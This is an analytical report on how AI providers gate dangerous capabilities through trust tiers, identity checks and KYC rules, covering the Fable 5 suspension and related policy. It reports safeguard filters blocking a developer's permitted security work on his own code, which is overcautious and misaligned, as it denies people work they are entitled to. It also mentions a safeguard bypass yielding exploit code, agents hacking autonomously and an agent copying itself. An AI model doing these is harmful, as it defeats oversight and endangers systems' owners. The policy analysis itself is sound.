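Most of these rules concern the act or its effect. Someone with Specialized Access may probe a power grid's software but may not damage the grid. Only the last rule concerns intent, and it covers just the intent that the user states. An attacker can avoid it by leaving out the motive or inventing a respectable one, so Anthropic has to rely on the application and later monitoring to catch that person.

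### Where each design breaks

Anthropic's tiers differ mostly in the filters around a shared model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This design lets Anthropic offer a new model at every tier as soon as the filters are ready. Ordinary users also lose little outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

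The filters, however, can stop the wrong people. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for simple flaws in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work and referred him to the verification programme. Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on one's own systems, and its help page lists this kind of search as needing no approval. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. This is one person's account, and he didn't name the Claude model he used, but his post got more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News.

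An attacker who gets a request past the filters may reach the full ability of the model behind them. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that the company had not yet built strong enough safeguards against misuse of such a model's hacking skills, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. Anthropic later made Fable's filters conservative, which protects against attackers but hinders people like the developer above. It also warns approved users to expect some blocks and refusals on work that their tier allows.

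With its separate Cyber models, OpenAI largely avoids refusing vetted professionals. The public model can keep its trained refusals, so someone who gets around its filters still has to get past those refusals. But OpenAI has to train and test a specialised model for each generation, and the result can be worse at some tasks, as GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was at writing reports. The specialised models can also fall behind the general ones, which had reached version 6.2 by late November, when the newest Cyber model was still GPT‑6 Cyber. Red now loosens the general models too, so OpenAI no longer relies on specialised training alone.

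A model that accepts 95% of sensitive requests will rarely refuse a thief who has taken over an approved account, or an approved tester who attacks a client. OpenAI therefore depends on safeguards outside the model, including identity checks, monitoring, and physical security keys, which it has required individual members to use since September 2026.

The model may also cause harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment (an AI pursuing something other than what its developer or user wants) as well as from misuse. The Hugging Face break-in showed what AI agents with hacking skills could do on their own, though GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was not involved. OpenAI advises customers to run its Cyber models in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to add a separate review step that checks risky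 actions before they happen. Goller told Poireault that these limits matter more than a model's guardrails, and that enforcing them "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". If so, a tier's safety depends partly on how carefully each customer sets up its own network, which the provider can ask about during approval but cannot control.

Anthropic has also tried giving people the results of a powerful model without letting them talk to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can try to steer the model towards harm. A product called Claude Security runs Mythos over a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This avoids much of the need to judge the user's intent, but it suits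 only tasks that can be defined in advance. A penetration tester who must respond to what a target system does next still needs direct access to the model.

### Biology

Anthropic's programme approves members for security work but leaves the biology filters in place at every tier, so a member with Specialized Access who asks about a biological virus gets the same treatment as the public.

Those filters were very broad when Fable 5 launched in June. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined them. In August it rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. According to Forkast, this led Fable 5 to pass about 85% fewer harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional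 biology research.

For those researchers, Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower: it is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. OpenAI's models may then give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weaponisation.

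This resembles the middle set of the BioTIER benchmark, which reserves virus engineering questions for verified scientists under institutional oversight. OpenAI's help page for the programme lists no separate tiers or user caps, and it gives no completion rates like those OpenAI published for security. OpenAI has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue that biologists outside the selected institutions can apply for, and outsiders can't tell how much more the models will answer for the scientists who are admitted.

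## What an identity check can show about a user's intent

In April 2026, OpenAI opened its security programme to thousands of individual applicants. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was now focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for admission, and hoped to automate them, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may use the tools. Such criteria suit recorded facts, like a name or a qualification, but there is no register of what people plan to do.

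Suppose two penetration testers apply for access. Both run small registered firms, hold the same certificates and have clean records. One will test clients' systems with permission, and the other plans to break into a former client's network. OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble telling them apart with the checks they run.

### Identity and registration

A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had already launched Verified Organization, an ID check that gave developers access to its advanced models, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. Applicants needed a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" intentionally broke its usage policies, as quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first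 step,’ say analysts*.

The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. The ID must be the physical original, and its portrait must match a selfie if OpenAI asks for one.

A match in an identity check shows that the person at the camera is probably the person on the document. The check also gives investigators a name to start from and makes it harder for someone who loses an account to verify another. These consequences may deter a tester with a career to lose, but both testers have genuine passports and would pass the check.

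An identity check covers only the person who takes it. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's 2025 check verified organisations, not their individual users. One employee could verify a whole firm, and OpenAI would learn nothing about colleagues who later used the account.

For a business, OpenAI may ask for a registration or tax number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the firm. It may compare these with public records. Organisations that want Daybreak first fill in an intake form. Persona, which also handles OpenAI's ID checks, then runs a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI itself assesses the organisation's eligibility and suitability, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

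These steps establish that the business legally exists, as both testers' firms do, and that the applicant is authorized to speak for it. OpenAI also asks businesses about their activities or intended use. This is the only item here that bears directly on intent, but the applicant writes the answer.

### Evidence of skill and permission

Anthropic asks for much more from organisations that want its Red Team tier, which permits building exploits. The evidence depends on who is applying.

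| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one sign of skill, such as professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report |
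| Established testing firm | One of these: a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws; authority to assign numbers in that list; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams; or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm | All of these: a business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with professional certificates; and proof of a job from the past year, such as a client's reference or a test report with confidential details removed |

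Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes the application harder to fake, but most of the evidence shows competence, which also makes an attacker more dangerous. The requirement does keep out beginners, who may gain the most from a model's help.

A record of past work is indirect evidence of good intent. Someone with years of satisfied clients has a business to protect, and the registration rule makes an impostor with a new company wait a year. Neither fact rules out a professional who has decided to misuse the access. The dishonest tester's redacted report could even describe a legitimate job for the client whose network the tester is now targeting.

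The two testers differ in whether they have permission, because the same attack is legitimate with the owner's consent and a crime without it. In-house and government teams must confirm that they get approval before each test, which is a general promise about future work. Anthropic's list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, although these firms attack other people's systems for a living. They do need a separate approval before using Claude for clients, for which they must explain how the service runs and who operates the model, and name a company officer who signs off. This gives Anthropic someone to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but the dishonest tester may be the officer who signs off for their firm.

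### Keeping the account in the same hands

Litan also worried that criminals would take over an account after its owner had passed the check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that OpenAI's identity check connects a real person to the account, and a hardware key protects the account at later logins.

OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak members to use a hardware key on 1 September 2026, though existing members had until 1 October to comply, according to its help page. The key stores a login credential that can't be copied to another device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it. New applicants must set up this protection before starting the ID check. OpenAI warns in its troubleshooting guide that members who later turn it off can lose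 approval, and must then verify again and reapply with no guarantee of success.

Anthropic asks organisations to attest to their own security. Even the lowest tier requires multi-factor authentication and software credentials that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. The Red Team tier adds company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff. The background checks come closest to a judgement of character, but the employer is responsible for them, and they can cover only past conduct.

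Account security helps establish that the person logging in is the one the provider approved. It would stop a thief who has an honest tester's password, but not a dishonest tester, who has a valid key.

### Monitoring after admission

After admitting members, the provider can compare what they do with what they said they would do, as Shah and colleagues proposed. Litan argued that companies need to profile users, analyse their behaviour and look for abnormal access. By default, Anthropic requires that its staff be able to review what automated safety systems flag. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, doesn't yet support such reviews, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models where it keeps no data, or where customers reach them through another company's platform. In those settings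 it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

Monitoring gives better evidence of intent than any document because it records conduct. If an in-house tester approved to work on an employer's software starts attacking a bank, the application was false or the plan has changed. The two testers in the example are harder to tell apart, because each attacks a company's network and says the company is a client. The honest tester has a contract that proves this, but it isn't in the provider's logs. A reviewer could ask for the contract, although the attack may have begun by then. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, which limits further harm but doesn't undo the first attack.

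### What screening does to 10,000 applicants

All this evidence is indirect, so a provider will admit some malicious applicants and reject some honest ones. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 100 are malicious, and screening rejects 90% of them and 10% of the honest applicants. It admits 10 malicious users and 8,910 honest ones, and rejects 990 honest people, or 11 for each malicious applicant it stops.

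The members are much safer as a group than the applicants were. Malicious people made up 1 in 100 applicants but only 1 in 892 members. Yet only 1 in 12 of the rejected applicants is malicious, so a rejection says little about anyone's character. The number of honest people turned away for each malicious applicant stopped is:

(share of honest rejected ÷ share of malicious rejected) × (honest applicants ÷ malicious applicants)

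Here that is (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (9,900 ÷ 100) = 11. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Case | Malicious admitted | Honest turned away | Honest turned away per malicious stopped | Malicious share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 990 | 11 | 1 in 892 |
| Only 10 applicants are malicious | 1 | 999 | 111 | 1 in 8,992 |
| Better preparation: screening rejects 50% of the malicious | 50 | 990 | About 20 | 1 in 179 |
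| Malicious applicants look exactly like honest ones | 90 | 990 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone rejected applies once more | 19 | 99 | 1.2 | 1 in 517 |

When malicious applicants are rarer, the provider stops a tenth as many attackers but still turns away about as many honest people. This could be worthwhile if one attacker could shut down a power grid, but would be hard to justify for a minor capability. When malicious applicants look exactly like honest ones, as the two testers do, screening rejects 1,000 people and leaves the proportion of malicious users unchanged.

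Counting the people admitted also underestimates the danger, because document checks mostly catch careless applicants. The ten who get through are likely to be more capable than the 90 who are rejected.

Anthropic allows another attempt after seven days. The last row assumes that a second application is as likely to succeed as the first. If so, allowing a retry admits nine in ten of the honest people rejected the first time, but nearly doubles the number of malicious users admitted. In practice, someone who lacks an accepted document will probably fail again, while someone who sent a blurry photograph will probably pass.

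Rejected applicants may not know why they were rejected. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had held access since mid-April described having to open a new account because the old one couldn't use the required security settings. The user completed Persona's identity check on the new account, then got a message that either the identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. OpenAI has also given access by mistake. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue members, apologised, and told them to reapply. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary models.

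### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Real applicants can be far better prepared than the careless majority. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

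All three are real companies with skilled engineers, so they could have passed a test of business registration or competence. An accurate identity check would have stopped them because they are in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, regardless of their intent.

Anthropic recognised the purpose by comparing accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless. The purpose became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic then used technical records to link the campaigns to the three companies, and in DeepSeek's case traced accounts to specific researchers. A check at sign-up looks at one applicant at a time, so it can't reveal a pattern across accounts.

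Checks at sign-up can still make fraud more expensive. Anthropic found that when accounts are easy to open, new ones replace those the provider bans. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, one ID could verify about four organisations a year, so 24,000 verified accounts would have taken about 6,000 IDs. Under the present limit of one per person, the same number of accounts would take 24,000 IDs. These checks help only where the provider requires them, and most people can use a chatbot without verification.

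Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. Trust tiers face the same risk, because a route that gives a deserving group better access also attracts people who pretend to belong to it. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the accounts had passed an identity check, so the case doesn't show how well such checks work. The attribution to the three companies is also Anthropic's own, with some support from industry partners.

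### The cost in privacy

In the invented example, 9,900 of the 10,000 people who hand over their documents are honest. Their IDs and face data become worth stealing, and a stolen face scan can't be replaced like a password. In *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, an opinion piece about checks on children's ages, Kolas (2026) describes two cases involving ID documents. Hackers breached a vendor for the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 government IDs. In September 2026, a dark-web service advertised 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences, which investigators reportedly traced to the company IDScan.net. Kolas doesn't link either case to Persona, but the concern applies to any company that stores such records.

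OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Persona, so a breach there could affect applicants to both programmes. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. According to Gioino (2026), the files showed that Persona ran facial recognition checks against watchlists and screened people against lists of politically exposed persons, whose public positions make them a corruption risk. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports 269 different checks in the software. Applicants who thought they were only confirming their names may therefore have been checked for more than that.

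Persona replied that the exposed site held no customer data and had never had federal customers. Its chief executive, Rick Song, wrote to Celeste, one of the researchers, that the site was still under development and that Persona did not want the US immigration agency ICE or the government to use its technology for surveillance. If this is right, the leak exposed software but no customer data. It showed what Persona's system could do, but not which checks OpenAI or Anthropic had ordered.

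Anthropic says it sets the rules for how Persona uses the data and how long Persona keeps it. It promises not to train models on identity data, and to share it with no one else unless legally required. Its contract also lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, not only to check the applicant. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, which leaves fewer copies to steal, though the contract terms would not help recover a passport scan once it was stolen.

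Users objected again in June, when Anthropic announced a privacy policy that covered ID scans and face data. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that some also disliked Persona's retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, an investor in both companies. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. His reply addresses the worry that every Claude user would need a passport, but applicants to the security programme must all still verify their identity. Although the policy says users may "choose" to verify, as Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted, a security researcher who declines can't join the programme.

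## Proposals and rules that would require know-your-customer checks

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the admission rules for their security programmes and can relax them whenever they like. Banks, by contrast, are legally required to check their customers. Several proposals would put a similar duty on AI companies or their suppliers. In June 2026 the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, but Anthropic had no means of doing so.

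### What the law demands of banks

American banks check their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act later extended. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, use this system as the model for a scheme of their own. A bank must:

- identify its customers
- assess how risky they are, and investigate the riskier ones more closely
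- find out who ultimately owns or controls a company that opens an account
- keep monitoring the account
- report suspicious activity to the government

When a new customer says they plan to import furniture, a bank can't verify that on the first day, but it can compare the statement with the payments that follow. If something looks wrong, the bank doesn't have to prove what the customer intends. It reports what it saw to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that can investigate.

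Most of the evidence on how well this works is about whether banks obey the rules. From 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Some split up their deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, and others hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule due in January 2024 would help by making companies name their true owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

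More reports do not necessarily mean less money laundering, and the costs are easier to measure than the benefits. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. FinCEN received $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, so these institutions pay nearly all the cost of the American system.

Banks also have international rules that AI companies lack. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes standards for its members to put into law and lists countries with weak safeguards. This makes it harder for a customer who fails a check in one country to move their money through another.

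### Screening people who order DNA

Lawmakers could require customer checks from companies that rent out computing power, companies that offer models, or, for biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order. DNA companies have the most experience with these checks. They can compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse any that match. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites this screening as a precedent for AI companies.

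A match alone isn't enough to decide whether to fill an order, since a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, so the company also has to check the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened both sequences and customers since 2009 under a voluntary protocol. In 2024 a US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework in May 2025.

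Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight one. It adds few new records, because the company selling the DNA already has the order and a delivery address. A customer can still alter a sequence, split an order between companies or obtain a pathogen some other way. Screening also does nothing to prevent hacking, which requires no physical ingredient.

### Companies that rent out computing power

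Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers rent them from cloud companies. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could simply rent one. The proposed scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured as the total number of calculations a customer buys. It would start at roughly what it took to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, and officials would review it regularly.
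2. The cloud company works out each customer's total from the chip-hours it bills, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the company collects its registration documents and the names of its directors and owners, and checks them against government registries. The customer also describes in general terms what the computing power is for. A customer that hasn't passed the checks by then loses access.
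4. The company watches for use that doesn't fit the description, such as signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
5. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, an owner based in a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than leading models need.
6. The government can order the company to pause or end the service, and can fine companies that ignore the rules.

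Egan and Heim argue that rented computing power is easier to control than exported chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but the United States can't recall a chip. The checks would also be fairly cheap, because they would affect only a handful of customers. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, which may already check whether the customer can pay.

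Know-your-customer checks are weakest at establishing what a customer intends to do with the computing power. Cloud companies promise customers privacy, and some sell services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. The companies would have to rely on outward signs, such as how many chips a customer rents and how the chips are connected. These signs may suggest that someone is training a model, but a model for designing medicines could look the same from outside as one for designing toxins.

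The scheme's threshold would also exclude some less powerful models that, as the paper acknowledges, already raise concerns about chemical weapons and hacking. Egan and Heim don't address computing power for running finished models, so the scheme would not affect someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a few rented chips, or any of the people who apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's security programmes.

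A large developer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a project between cloud companies. To detect this, the companies would have to compare customer lists, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what companies may share, and a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. They add that requiring every large customer to be a real legal entity would make it harder for an AI agent to rent computers to copy itself.

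The cloud company would hold the identity records, and the government would receive reports only on high-risk customers. Nobody would need to read a customer's data or code. Customers who care a lot about privacy might still move to countries with lighter rules, so Egan and Heim want an international body like the one for banking.

### The Commerce Department's rules

The idea of checking cloud customers is older than this proposal. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record who opens accounts, to combat cyberattacks. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when President Biden left office a year later, and Trump then revoked the Biden order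 that the AI reporting requirement relied on.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the Trump administration had in practice attached know-your-customer requirements to particular deals and countries. Many of these requirements matched those in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Trump's officials declined to enforce.

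A general rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips remotely despite limits on selling the chips to China. Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling them this access. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

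Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

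To comply, a data centre has to know who owns its customers, so the rule in effect creates a partial KYC duty. The need for a licence depends on where the customer's parent company is based and how much computing power it uses, so a Chinese film studio and a Chinese weapons designer would both trigger it. Egan and Heim had advised against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would lose American companies business and encourage China to build its own chips. They preferred to restrict only organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign bodies under special trade controls. The November rule is broader than that. It relies on where a company is based, which is much easier to establish than what the company plans to do, although a shell company could still hide the real parent.

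The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

### Companies that offer models

A know-your-customer duty on model providers would come closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage may restrain powerful states from racing for dominance. To keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, they propose other measures, including tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and giving AI companies incentives to detect and prevent malicious use.

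*Superintelligence Strategy* treats KYC as a hard part of this plan. It classes validating KYC information as a "wicked" problem, meaning one that is open-ended and where each attempted solution can create new difficulties, whereas training a model to refuse harmful requests is a "tame" technical problem with clear criteria for success. The identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic fit the "wicked" description, since they turn away honest applicants and still admit well-prepared impostors.

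Compulsory checks would stop a person rejected by one provider from simply going to a less careful competitor under the same law. A model provider can also compare users' requests with their stated purpose, which a cloud company usually can't. But the provider would hold people's identities together with their conversations, which is more sensitive than holding a cloud company's invoices. The checks would cost more than they would for cloud companies if the duty covered millions of ordinary users, and less if it covered only the riskiest capabilities. Either way, the duty would not cover anyone who runs an open-weight model.

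Lawmakers have so far focused on how developers behave. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft federal bill. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A developer could publish a thorough safety framework under such laws and still know little about its customers.

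### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

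On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

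The order left Americans free to use both models, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

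Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported a different account from administration officials, who said that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

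Access returned in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A small group of security partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government-approved list, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | Public again, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks about restoring the other partners |

The letter of 26 June also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. On the same day, OpenAI said it had limited the launch of GPT‑5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

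Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to inform it of any malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's duty to report resembles a bank's, but the company accepted it in a private settlement, and no statute defines what counts as malicious activity.

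Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technical side of the settlement. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

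Anthropic maintained that the bypass had never been very dangerous. It tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government never published a technical case for its view. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

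### Nationality and purpose

Lutnick's order stated a concern about purpose but restricted access by nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the order covers military intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order barred every foreign national. Its licence requirement therefore applied to a Canadian protecting a hospital's network but not to an American planning to break into it.

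A reasonable argument for using nationality is that it is easier to prove than a purpose. It is also a useful test when the worry is a foreign state, which can supply its agents with good qualifications and a plausible story. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide ban on that basis unprecedented. The ban was also poorly suited to the danger, since a hostile intelligence service could recruit an American or steal an American's account.

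Nationality is also hard to check because many people reach a model through their employer's software rather than their own account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that they might have to control foreign employees' and contractors' access through internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passes requests to a restricted model. A sales team in Toronto might be using Fable 5 inside another company's product without knowing it. The ID checks that Anthropic was preparing for some users in June, described in PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), might not establish nationality, because a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

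The government's own exemption moved away from nationality. The letter of 26 June set up a trust gate in which the government chose the member organisations, so a foreign engineer at an approved organisation could use Mythos 5 and an American at an unapproved one could not. Lutnick could remove an organisation at will, and there were no published criteria for approval like those OpenAI and Anthropic give their applicants. When Fable 5 returned, users didn't have to prove their nationality or purpose. Anthropic had changed a filter to fix the problem, which was a way past the filters.

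Whether Commerce had the power to act is disputed. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the user didn't receive the technology or its source code. Congress was still considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. The government might reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic had complained. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds that argument weak, because the rules don't treat the possibility of extracting a technology as its release. November's remote-access rule avoids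 part of this difficulty by requiring the licence for the chips, which are physical goods.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more broadly that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. The suspension partly contradicts this, because Anthropic took both models offline worldwide within hours of receiving a single letter. Anthropic could serve as the chokepoint because it alone controlled the service, but an open-weight model has no such operator. Isaac Harris, who runs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters that it was still unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous and had fewer guardrails.

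## Payment as a gate: Grok's image editing in January 2026

When X restricted Grok's image tool in January 2026, it required only a subscription and didn't check users' nationality, profession or purpose. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* gave the price as $8 a month, but Burgess reported in *X didn't fix Grok's 'undressing' problem* that the message to non-subscribers linked to a $395 annual plan.

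### What a subscription changes

A price deters people who want a feature only a little. Someone who would alter a stranger's photo as a joke may not pay to do it. But a subscription costs the same however much the subscriber uses it, so it deters the heaviest users least. At $8 a month, someone who makes 400 images pays two cents for each. People who already subscribe for other reasons pay nothing extra. St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already had verified status, which comes with a paid subscription.

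*Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, argues that billing records make subscribers easier to identify, and that banned users will find it harder to return if every new account needs billing details. CIR concedes that users can get around this by paying in cryptocurrency, but thinks that even this step would put off casual users.

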